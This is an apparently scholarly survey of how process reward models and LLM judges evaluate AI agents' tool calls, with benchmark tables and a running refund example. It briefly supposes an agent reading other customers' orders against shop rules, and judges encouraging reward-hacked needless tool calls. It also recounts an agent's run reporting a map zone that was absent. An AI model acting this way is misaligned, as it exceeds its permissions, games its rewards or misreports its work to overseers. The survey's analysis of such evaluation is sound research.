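Line 3 follows from line 2 no matter what happens in the shop, and for logic problems, software can confirm this. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) uses a symbolic prover, a program that works out whether a conclusion follows from given facts. The prover verifies each line of a correct solution and checks that a planted error doesn't follow from the lines before it. But no program can settle every step of the refund from the trajectory alone. Even a tool's confirmation may not be enough. In an example from *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent's code ran without an error and reported that it had saved a map with a 5.5-kilometre risk zone in pink, but the map had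 no such zone.

A proof can be hard to check even when all the evidence is on the page. According to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), one wrong assertion can make a whole proof unsound while every other line remains valid, with nothing on the surface to reveal the error. The text of a trajectory, meanwhile, is often enough to expose a wrong tool call, such as a $160 refund for a lamp that the search result lists at $40. Checking tool use differs most from checking reasoning when it involves facts that the agent never looked up.

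*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives irreversible actions as a main reason for checking an agent's individual steps. A model can correct a wrong line of algebra, but it can't unsend an email. This difference is much smaller in a sandbox, where an agent can undo a bad file edit almost as easily as a model can correct algebra. Reversibility also affects how much harm a mistake does more than how hard it is to spot. A judge needs the same evidence to see that $160 is the wrong amount whether or not the shop can get the money back.

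Agents often take sensible steps that don't directly advance the task, because they have to find out what the environment contains. One agent in Qiu and colleagues' study guessed that a data file had a column called "dataset", got an error and had to check the file's actual structure. Mathematics has unproductive steps too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled solutions for OpenAI, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made hardly any progress. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a separate label, "OK", for reasoning steps that are correct but redundant. The main difference is that an algebra problem states everything the solver needs, while an agent may have to try something to learn what it needs.

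Mathematics problems can also be solved in more than one way. A solver could divide 200 by 5 without writing an equation, and many theorems have several different proofs. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the final answers but withheld reference solutions, so as not to bias them towards one route. In mathematics, any valid route to the answer is usually acceptable. But an agent can reach the right refund by reading five other customers' orders, which the shop's rules may forbid, and a judge has to know those rules to mark the step as wrong.

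Whether an answer key exists depends more on the task than on the field. Test sets such as τ-bench specify the correct end state for a refund. A proof has no short answer to look up, so Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had people label the individual steps of solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, for which a correct final answer isn't enough.

Checking tool use includes checking reasoning, because agents reason while they act. To make the right refund, the agent has to work out that "the lamp" means item 1 and that the desk isn't part of the request. If the shop refunded half the price of a scratched lamp, the agent would also have to calculate the $20 refund. A judge can check such inferences much as it would check algebra, but it also has to check them against the shop's records and rules.

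### Step checking in mathematics

Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, the first large collection of human verdicts on reasoning steps. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the collection, they stopped at the first negative step.

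The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimated the probability that each step was right. They multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution, and got the best results when they counted neutral steps as positive. Given 100 attempts at each of a set of recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the model picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model. The two models were trained on different data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment with matched data.

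PRM800K was mainly for training. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test with 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from primary school to olympiad level. A judge has to name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. Only the earliest is required because later steps are hard to classify. If a solver gets x = 2 when it should be 3, the next line may be valid algebra with the wrong number in it. *AutoPRM* (2024) dealt with the same problem by marking every step after the first significant error as incorrect.

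Even experts found the labelling hard. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions. Three of them had to agree on each case, and the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because five annotators couldn't produce that majority. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on the easiest problems and 51.8% did on the hardest. Such solutions are like an agent that refunds an eligible customer without checking eligibility.

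Unlike AJ-Bench's F1, ProcessBench's is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without. In 2024 the best process reward model scored 56.5, GPT-4o 61.9 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini 87.9. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, list 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct, 79.3 for Claude 4.7 Opus and 85.2 for a model with only 4 billion parameters that they trained themselves. The 2024 o1-mini score is still the highest in their comparison, but the comparison leaves out the strongest reasoning models of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

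Later research used harder material. Pandit and colleagues spent more than 500 person-hours labelling steps that leading models wrote for recent, open-ended problems. They tested 29 evaluators, and most of the open ones did worse than the closed ones. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found a smaller gap on competition proofs. Small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones but up to about 25% less consistent. With better prompts, one of the small models, Qwen3.5-35B, matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

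### AgentProcessBench: 8,509 labelled steps

AgentProcessBench brings this kind of step labelling to tool use. Fan, Chen and colleagues took 200 tasks, 50 from each of four sources. HotpotQA and GAIA require searching for information, while BFCL and τ²-bench require calls to a given set of tools. Five models attempted each task, which produced 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps. Two people labelled every step independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

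| Label | Meaning | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct, and advances the task | A search with the right customer number |
| 0 | Reasonable, with little or no effect | A search that times out |
| −1 | Wrong or harmful | A refund for the desk |

The researchers also used an *error-propagation rule*, which gives −1 to every later step that depends on an error, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Suppose the agent mistypes the customer number, finds a stranger's lamp, refunds it and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The search, the refund and the message all get −1, even though the refund call correctly copies its values from the search result. If the agent had noticed the wrong name and searched again with the right number, the second search would have got +1.

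The two annotators gave the same label to 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767). That may overstate how clear the labels are, because both annotators could see official solutions and suggested labels from three language models. The suggestions could have pulled them towards the same verdict. As a check, another group labelled 100 trajectories without the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan, Chen and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier. The five-point drop leaves room for some bias too, though probably not much, since the final labels matched the three models' labels only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time.

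The researchers tested 20 judges. *Step accuracy* is the share of all steps on which a judge gives the same label as the human annotators. *First-error accuracy* is the share of trajectories in which the judge gives its first −1 to the same step as the annotators, or correctly gives none. The table shows the eight pairs in which the same model, or two closely related versions of it, ran without and with "thinking" (extended reasoning before the reply).

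| Judge | Step accuracy, without → with thinking | First-error accuracy, without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% → 81.6% | 55.0% → 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4% → 75.9% | 56.8% → 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% → 72.8% | 55.2% → 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% → 71.0% | 58.3% → 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-2507 | 65.0% → 68.5% | 43.9% → 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% → 63.2% | 40.7% → 46.0% |
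| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 58.9% → 60.0% | 44.4% → 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% → 58.8% | 38.9% → 44.1% |

Going by the paper's label shares, roughly 63% of steps are +1, 32% are −1 and 5% are neutral, so a judge that marked every step +1 would get about 63% right. Eight of the eleven Qwen3 and Llama models did worse. Gemini scored 81.6%, not far below the 84.1% that people scored without seeing the models' labels. Newer judges may well have closed that gap.

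Finding the first error is harder than judging a single step, partly because the judge has to get several verdicts right in a row. If the first error is at step 4, the judge has to pass three steps and flag the fourth. If each verdict is independent and has an 81.6% chance of being right, the chance of doing so is 0.816⁴, or about 44%. Fan, Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake also causes others, which makes the original harder to pick out. Both reasons apply to checking reasoning too. On Chi and Wang's logic problems, Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found only 82.5% of first errors.

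On the longest quarter of trajectories in each source, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points, while step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points. The paper doesn't report how often two people agreed on the first error, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 65.8% and 100% is due to mistakes by the judge.

**Positive and neutral labels.** The researchers examined the mistakes of Gemini 3 Flash and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B. Both gave +1 too often, Qwen3-30B more than Gemini. For a shop, this is more dangerous than giving +1 too rarely, because the judge lets wrong refunds through.

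Both judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked +1. Fan, Chen and colleagues explain that the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses what it found. Yet in their prompt they instruct judges to consider only the information the agent had at the time, so a judge that follows the prompt has to guess whether a search will turn out to be useful.

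People and models also disagree about usefulness outside this test set. *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching, compared its step labels with those of a frontier model. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the label depended on whether a step added useful information. Automatic evaluators in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also agreed with people less about an agent's process than about its outcome.

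Since about 5% of the labels are neutral, a judge that never marked a step neutral would lose only about five points of step accuracy. The harm could be greater in training, because an evaluator that marks pointless searches +1 rewards them as much as useful ones. This could encourage the needless searching that Ma, Huang and colleagues observed.

Fan, Chen and colleagues also tested whether step labels help to pick the best of eight attempts at GAIA questions. They tried four rules: take the first attempt the judge considers successful, take the one with the most +1 steps, take the one with the highest share of +1 steps, or use the judge's overall verdict first and its step labels second. The paper calls the models in this test generators, but elsewhere it lists the same results by "step evaluator", so the models are almost certainly the judges.

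| Judge | Overall verdict | Verdict, then steps | Most +1 steps | Highest share of +1 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 43.4% | 41.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 58.5% | 49.1% | 54.7% |

Adding step labels to the overall verdict helped every judge. But a majority vote among the eight answers, which needs no judge, scored 49.1%, and only three of the five judges beat it even with both. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%. All these percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so DeepSeek's rise from 56.6% to 64.2% amounts to four questions and Gemini's gain to one.

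The error-propagation rule seemed to help the better judges. When they judged each step without regard to earlier errors, the thinking version of DeepSeek dropped from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini from 58.5% to 52.8%. DeepSeek without thinking rose from 49.1% to 52.8%, perhaps because, with the rule, a weaker judge that wrongly flags one step spreads the mistake over the rest of the run.

Choosing by the share of correct steps can also favor attempts that end too early. An agent that made one sensible search and stopped would have a perfect share. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it often gave up early on hard tasks.

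### Is tool use harder to judge?

Fan, Chen and colleagues conclude that evaluating open-ended tool use is "fundamentally harder" than verifying mathematics. They inferred this from the errors they saw, without testing any judge on mathematics.

A later study with the same first author comes closer to a direct comparison, because Fan, Cong and colleagues ran the same small models on both test sets. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B-2507 scored 60.3 on ProcessBench and 43.7 on AgentProcessBench, and the non-thinking version scored 63.8 and 42.5. The two scores measure nearly the same ability, since both require the judge to locate the first error or recognise that there is none, except that ProcessBench gives flawed and flawless solutions equal weight.

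These results support the claim, but two things weaken that support. The thinking model scored 60.4 on the HotpotQA part of AgentProcessBench, about the same as on mathematics, so the results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The labels also differ in quality, because Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions on which experts couldn't agree, while AgentProcessBench's annotators discussed such cases and kept them. Some of the apparent difficulty of tool use may therefore come from disputed steps that the mathematical test would have left out.

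Fan, Cong and colleagues also trained the models to judge, using a method that suggests why the two fields might differ. The judge writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. Its reward depends only on that last prediction. The hope is that a judge will learn to check steps because doing so helps it predict the outcome. The researchers derive a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

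I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

Here *Z* is the written reasoning, *Y* the true step labels, *D* the true outcome and *R* the model's internal representation of the attempt before it reasons. The left side measures how much information the reasoning gives about the step labels. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning. The second term depends on *P_e*, how often the judge predicts the outcome wrongly. The third term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known.

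In the algebra solution, the third term is zero because four correct lines guarantee the right answer, and a wrong line leads to a wrong answer unless another mistake cancels it. Agents, however, can fail without taking a visibly wrong step, for example by stopping too soon or collecting too little evidence. Step labels therefore predict the outcome less well, and training on outcomes teaches less about individual steps.

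The results fit this account. Training raised the thinking model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, but only from 43.7 to 49.1 on AgentProcessBench. Even the smaller gain is uncertain. A larger model, Qwen3-8B with thinking, rose from 41.5 to 46.0 in the later study, but the original AgentProcessBench paper had already reported 46.0 for it without this training.

Correct steps and correct outcomes are also only weakly linked in hard mathematics, where about half of the correct answers in ProcessBench's hardest part came from flawed solutions. Training still raised the thinking model's score there from 59.4 to 80.0. Something else, such as noisier labels or facts missing from the trajectory, probably contributes to the difference between tool use and mathematics.

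### Why thinking may have helped these judges

Thinking improved step accuracy in all eight pairs on AgentProcessBench and first-error accuracy in six. In AgentJudgeBench, turning one judge's reasoning on or off changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points. The contrast is more surprising because thinking helped on AgentProcessBench even though its prompt already makes every judge discuss each step in its reply before giving any labels.

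Neither study tested what causes the difference, so the explanations here are conjectures. The most plausible is that AgentProcessBench gives a judge more to work out. Its trajectories average 8.5 steps and include tool results, and the judge has to trace which later steps depend on an error. The plans in AgentJudgeBench are short and contain no tool results, and the scores depend on the names and order of calls. Ma, Wang and colleagues similarly found that reasoning helped a judge that had to search a long history for a value, but not one that received a note with the expected value. Fan, Cong and colleagues found that in mathematics, a model scored 63.8 on ProcessBench when it reasoned in writing and 47.5 when it gave only labels.

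One result fits this explanation poorly. The judges that Shi and colleagues gave tools had a lot to work out, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as well without reasoning as with it.

The scoring in AgentJudgeBench may also have hidden any benefit. Its prompt told judges without a reference to give full marks by default, and Verma and colleagues report that pairs of these judges gave the same score 92.6% of the time on average. Better reasoning can't change the results much if nearly every verdict is the same.

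Or the difference may lie in the models. AgentJudgeBench switched reasoning on and off in only one judge, QwQ-32B, whose training for reasoning may shape its verdicts even with the written reasoning turned off. Fan, Chen and colleagues also found almost no effect with one of their judges, GPT-5.2. Some of the gains they did find may come from different sampling settings, since only the judges without thinking always chose the most probable next word.

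An experiment could separate these explanations by giving several judges the same trajectories, with and without the tool results, and turning thinking on and off for each version. If thinking helped only when the tool results were present, the most likely cause would be the amount of evidence the judges had to work through.

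## Whether judges built for reasoning or chat carry over to tool calls

Instead of building an evaluator for its refund agent from scratch, a shop could use a process reward model made for mathematics, a reward model made for choosing between chat answers, or a large general language model with a suitable prompt. Several research groups argue that tool calls need specialised evaluators. In their tests, small mathematical evaluators do badly on tool calls and chat reward models give uneven results, but the case against large general models is much weaker.

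### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models for chat usually learn from pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. Agarwal and colleagues at IBM used the same method for tool calls. Their formula for the probability that one call beats another, given earlier, is known as the *Bradley-Terry model* and dates from 1952. Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

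loss = −ln P(right call beats wrong call)

In one example pair, the right call refunds the lamp with `refund_item` and the wrong call uses `refund_order`. If the model starts by scoring the right call 0.2 and the wrong one 0.6, the probability P that the right call wins is about 0.40, and the loss is 0.91. Training raises the first score and lowers the second in proportion to 1 − P, which is 0.60 here. Once the scores reach 2.0 and 0.5, P is 0.82, the loss is 0.20 and 1 − P is only 0.18. Training therefore adjusts the scores most on pairs that the model still gets wrong.

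The term that keeps scores centred on zero adds a penalty of 0.01 times the square of their sum. The penalty is about 0.06 for scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and zero for scores of 0.75 and −0.75, which have the same gap.

The formula is not specific to tools, so what the model learns depends on the pairs it is trained on. A model trained on chat answers may favour whatever looks generous or thorough, which could include refunding the whole order. Only pairs that contrast an item refund with an order refund will teach it the difference directly.

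Agarwal and colleagues made 180,000 pairs for this purpose. They gave requests from public data sets to 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and used the calls that differed from the stored reference as the wrong half of each pair, so the mistakes are ones that real models make. They also replaced the names of functions and arguments with random strings to stop the models from repeating memorised calls. For example, `refund_item` might become `kq7_zt`, and a model would have to work out what the function does from its description.

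The procedure's weakness is that it counts any difference from the reference as an error. If the agent refunded the lamp correctly but also stated the currency, the procedure would label the call wrong, and the reward model would learn to score it lower.

### Evaluators made for mathematics

ToolPRMBench, the source of the earlier file-copying example, tests whether process reward models carry over to tool calls. It has 984 pairs of possible next actions from four test sets of tool use: GTA, ToolTalk, BFCL and ToolSandbox. For each pair, an evaluator sees the run so far and the tool descriptions, and has to pick the right action, so guessing would score 50%.

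For some pairs, Li, Yao and colleagues followed a correct run and had a model propose a different action at one step. For the others, they let an agent run freely and, when it failed, had a language model find the first wrong step and write a correction.

They also trained their own evaluators from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 542 pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox. One version learned to imitate the right choices, another also imitated reasoning written by GPT-5-mini, and a third learned by reinforcement learning with GRPO. These are some of the results, in percent:

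| Evaluator | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (mathematics) | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
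| Math-Shepherd (mathematics) | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Llemma-7B (mathematics) | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| Specialist, imitating choices | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| Specialist, GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

The three mathematical models averaged between 51% and 53%, hardly better than guessing. Their training may not be the main reason, because they are also small. Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size, averaged 53.7%, and Llama 3 8B averaged 44.8%. These three models are no use for judging tool calls, but a large model trained mostly in mathematics might still succeed.

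Accuracy can also vary widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-Math-7B picked the correct action in 69.4% of ToolTalk pairs but only 29.7% of GTA pairs, while guessing would score about 50% on both. The model probably responds to some feature of the actions that has little to do with correctness.

An inaccurate evaluator can make an agent perform worse. Li, Yao and colleagues used several evaluators to choose the best of eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. When the evaluator scored below 50% accuracy on ToolPRMBench, the agent often did worse than with no selection.

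### Where the specialist's lead comes from

The GRPO specialist scored 78.6% on average, compared with 73% to 75% for the three commercial models, which are probably far larger. But its lead comes entirely from BFCL. Without BFCL, the commercial models average 84% to 85% and the specialist 76.0%.

The specialist had also trained on data from BFCL and ToolSandbox, though not on the same requests. On the two sources it had never trained on, it averaged 79.0%, while the commercial models averaged between 84.9% and 92.3%. A team whose tools appear in neither BFCL nor ToolSandbox would probably do better with one of the commercial models.

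That comparison may favour the commercial models, because some of them helped select the pairs. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash each voted on whether the action labelled as right was strictly better. Li, Yao and colleagues kept the pairs that all three approved, dropped those that all three rejected and had people check some of the rest. So some pairs whose labels GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku disagreed with were removed before those two models were tested.

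This makes their results on BFCL more surprising. Of the 14 evaluators that hadn't trained on ToolPRMBench's data, 13 scored below 50%. Qwen3-4B's 30.1% is too low to be explained by chance, so something about these pairs consistently leads evaluators to choose the wrong action.

Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation. In a check of 100 randomly chosen pairs, people agreed with 96 of the labels. More than a third of all pairs come from BFCL, so widespread errors there should have caused more disagreement.

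Another possibility is that the right action often depends on a restriction that is easy to overlook. In the file-copying example, changing directory looks like a detour, while copying looks like progress. GPT-5 might account for the restriction when asked to confirm that changing directory is better, yet miss it when choosing by itself. That would also explain how it could approve these pairs and then fail on them, but the study doesn't test this.

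The specialist may have learned such restrictions from its 243 BFCL training pairs. It could instead have learned to recognise the style of the language model that wrote the corrections. That seems less likely, because imitation training should easily teach a stylistic cue, yet the two imitation-trained versions were trained on the same pairs and reached only 47.7% and 57.7% on BFCL.

The best evidence for specialised training comes from comparing Qwen3-4B before and after it. On GTA and ToolTalk, which were not in the training data, GRPO on a few hundred pairs raised the model's average from 64.9% to 79.0%. Qwen3-14B, which is more than three times as large, averaged 77.4% without this training. The benefit depended on the training method, since the versions trained by imitation dropped to 51.6% and 56.0% on the same two sources.

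Few teams have even a few hundred labelled mistakes. Li, Yao and colleagues produced some by inserting errors into correct runs from GTA and ToolTalk. Training on pairs of correct and altered runs improved results on GTA by more than 22% in relative terms, but brought little or no gain on ToolTalk.

### Evaluators made for chat, and IBM's ToolRM

Agarwal and colleagues built FC-RewardBench, a test with 1,500 pairs from BFCL's single-turn tests. In each pair, one call matches the reference and the other is a mistake by one of 25 models. The mistake is a wrong value in 650 pairs, the wrong function in 403 and the wrong number of calls in 245. The remaining 202 wrong calls omit an optional argument (78) or a required one (45), give a value of the wrong type (43), add an argument that doesn't belong (21) or are malformed (15).

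The researchers tested eight reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all of which do well on RewardBench, a test based mostly on chat, reasoning and safety. The models' scores on tool calls were uneven and generally below the best. Six open language models with 70 to 685 billion parameters, prompted as judges, all scored above 80%. IBM's ToolRM reward models with 7 and 14 billion parameters beat all of them, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter version beat the judge gpt-oss-120b.

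The test favored ToolRM. According to the researchers' lists of models, 1,088 of the 1,500 wrong calls (73%) came from models that had also produced wrong calls for ToolRM's training. ToolRM had trained on different requests, but it had already seen these models' typical mistakes. Nearly half of the wrong calls came from a single model with only half a billion parameters, so the test is also weak evidence of how well the judges catch a strong agent's subtler mistakes. None of the six judges was a leading commercial model.

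Reward models that score high on FC-RewardBench do seem to be more useful in practice. Agarwal and colleagues used 11 reward models to pick the best of 32 candidate calls from six agents on five other test sets. The correlation between FC-RewardBench score and success at picking calls averaged 0.84, and ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on the agent. Three of the 11 were versions of ToolRM, which did well on both measures, so they may account for much of the correlation. The score could be a weaker guide for a developer choosing between two good specialists.

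**Small agents gained most.** On those five test sets, Qwen3-0.6B's average accuracy rose from 39.5% with a single attempt to 64.4% when ToolRM chose from 32 attempts, slightly above Qwen3-32B's 63.8% with a single attempt. xLAM-2-32B, a Salesforce model built for tool use, gained only 2.1 points. Stronger agents make fewer mistakes, so choosing among their attempts improves accuracy less.

The results on BFCL are more mixed. The table compares a single attempt with ToolRM-14B's choice from 32:

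| Agent | All of BFCL | Multi-turn part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.7% → 61.1% | 10.3% → 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7% → 67.1% | 26.4% → 31.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.2% → 70.6% | 38.3% → 39.6% |
| xLAM-2-1B | 54.1% → 57.3% | 35.1% → 34.3% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 71.1% → 72.5% | 67.0% → 61.6% |
| xLAM-2-32B | 76.3% → 76.5% | 65.3% → 63.3% |

All four xLAM models tested got worse on multi-turn tasks. Two of the larger Qwen3 models also got worse when the smaller ToolRM-7B was the evaluator. Adding this specialized evaluator can reduce the performance of an agent that already handles long tasks well.

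A count of errors on single-turn tests suggests one reason. With Qwen3-1.7B as the agent, ToolRM-14B reduced total errors from 742 to 573 and wrong values from 321 to 231. But calls that the agent shouldn't have made at all increased from 185 to 210. If a customer asked how long refunds take, ToolRM might prefer a well-formed refund call to a plain answer. Only 10,000 of its 180,000 training pairs covered requests that no available tool could satisfy.

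This bias could do more damage in a multi-turn task, where an unnecessary call can change records that were already right. The researchers didn't test whether the bias caused the losses. If a judge with this bias supplied the reward for training agents, it could also encourage needless calls like those in tool-call hacking.

**Filtering training data.** Agarwal and colleagues also used ToolRM-14B to choose training examples for another model, Llama 3.1 8B. They started with 16,000 examples and compared training on all of them, on a random half and on the half that ToolRM scored highest:

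| Training data | Average over six test sets | API-Bank, level 1 | API-Bank, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 67.9% | 66.2% |
| All 16,000 | 61.0% | 57.4% | 63.5% |
| Random 8,000 | 58.4% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| Best 8,000 | 62.5% | 63.7% | 66.2% |

Training on the best half of the data beat training on the full set on average, but the entire advantage comes from the two API-Bank tests. Across the other four test sets, the best half did slightly worse than the full set and no better than the random half. On API-Bank, the model did at least as well before this training. The filter therefore seems to have removed examples that damaged an ability the model already had, which is useful, but less so than the average suggests.

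### A second ToolRM that writes out its reasons

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) also used the name ToolRM for a separate project in *One Model to Critique Them All*. They trained judges that read two responses, explain their reasoning and choose the better one, while IBM's reward model only outputs a score.

To build the training pairs, they collected tool-use conversations from seven public data sets, cut each one off before a response by the assistant and had five models write a new response. A fixed rule then scored each new response against the original:

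1. If the number of calls is wrong, or the response contains the same call twice, the score is 0.
2. Otherwise, the rule pairs each reference call with the most similar predicted call to the same function. If there is none, that reference call gets 0.
3. Each pair's score is the number of arguments with matching names and values, divided by the number of different argument names in the two calls together.
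4. The response's score is the average over the reference calls.

For the refund, the rule gives these scores:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Refund the lamp, $40 | 1.00 |
| Refund the lamp and state the currency | 0.75 |
| Refund the desk, $40 | 0.67 |
| Refund the desk, $160 | 0.33 |
| `refund_order` | 0 |
| Refund the lamp, then the desk | 0 |

This rule treats both ways of refunding the whole order as complete failures, while the partial-credit rule gave one of them 0.90. But the two responses in a training pair only need to have different scores, so the preferred one can also be wrong. A judge could learn to prefer refunding the desk for $40 over refunding it for $160. It would also learn that stating the currency makes a correct refund worse.

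The researchers dropped conversations in which all five models got full marks and those in which none did. From the rest they selected 30,000 pairs, balancing the sources and the size of the score differences and giving priority to responses with many calls and arguments. A model trained on random pairs was 4.6 points less accurate in the final test than one trained on these pairs.

During training with GRPO, the judge generated eight verdicts on each pair and received a reward of 1 for each right choice and 0 for each wrong one. Nobody had to write example explanations for it to imitate. An earlier attempt to have the judge score one response at a time had failed because the model learned to copy the distribution of scores instead of analysing the responses.

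The researchers thought IBM's wrong calls were too easy for strong judges. Their own test, TRBench-BFCL, has 2,983 pairs with mistakes by seven strong models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also adds multi-turn tasks, in which the judge compares all the calls from a whole turn. The table shows some of the results, with overall accuracy weighted by the number of pairs in each part:

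| Evaluator | Output | All pairs | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Choice | 59.4% | 41.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Choice | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, before training | Choice | 57.6% | 33.5% |
| The same model after training | Choice | 71.9% | 52.1% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Score | 70.2% | 59.8% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Score | 71.2% | 61.2% |

Skywork-Reward and InternLM2-7B-Reward are general reward models with no special training for tool calls. They nearly match the specialist overall and beat it on multi-turn tasks. This looks like strong evidence that chat evaluators carry over to tool calls.

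The scoring favours reward models, however. A judge that chooses between two responses must pick the better one in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25%. A reward model scores each response separately and needs to be right only once, so guessing would score 50%. If we rescale the results so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100, the specialist gets 62 overall, Claude 52 and InternLM2 42. On multi-turn tasks, the specialist gets 36, and o3 and InternLM2 get 22 each.

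The correction is rough, because a judge that always picked the first response would score 0% rather than 25%. But it supports the researchers' main claim that training helped, makes the chat reward models look much less impressive, and shows that multi-turn tasks were hard for every evaluator. The published version by Li, Tu and colleagues, from July 2026, reports a maximum gain from training of 17.9%, up from 14.3%. It also adds specialists that output scores and an experiment that uses ToolRM to train agents.

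Specialised training made less difference when the judge had to help an agent. On 823 tasks from another test set, ACEBench, choosing the best of 16 responses raised accuracy over a single attempt by 3.2 points with the trained judge and 1.9 with the untrained one. When the agent revised its call after reading a critique, accuracy rose by 11.4 points with the trained judge and 9.4 with the untrained one. The larger benefit of training was shorter output, which fell from an average of 3,211 tokens to 1,111.

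### Whole trajectories

These tests mostly concern single calls or turns. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that compares entire runs, built from tasks with real MCP tools. It covers planning, recovery from errors, requests that the available tools can't help with and harmful requests that the agent should refuse. The worse run in a pair might keep repeating a call that returns an error, or stick to a plan after the user has changed the budget. Some pairs have the same calls and results and differ only in what the agent writes.

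The researchers tested reward models that output scores, reward models that write out their reasoning, and general language models as judges. All three had serious difficulties, and accuracy fell sharply on long runs. The labels came from a panel of language models. Two people who checked 291 pairs agreed well with each other (kappa 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the task type), but that doesn't show how well they agreed with the panel.

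Specialists can still be useful for training agents. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read a whole run, write a critique and give a score from 0 to 1. They then added 0.3 times this score to the usual reward for a correct answer. In another version, the agent also made a second attempt after reading the critique, and both attempts counted in training. The percentages the paper reports for GAIA fit a set of 103 questions:

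| Training of the agent | GAIA questions answered | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 35 of 103 | 43.5% |
| With the evaluator's score | 38 of 103 | 45.3% |
| With its score and critiques | 45 of 103 | 46.2% |

The score alone led to a gain of three questions, which could be chance. The critiques seem to have helped more. But the specialist's training data was labelled by GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger general model, and Fan, Feng and colleagues didn't compare the two as evaluators. Their result therefore shows that a smaller model can learn useful judgments from a general model, but leaves open whether it improves on them.

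### The case for specialists and the case for general models

Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that size and general ability help but that specialised training remains crucial. Results from three separate groups support this, since each improved small models considerably by training them on tool calls. Agarwal and colleagues found the large judges they tested fairly accurate and object mainly to the cost.

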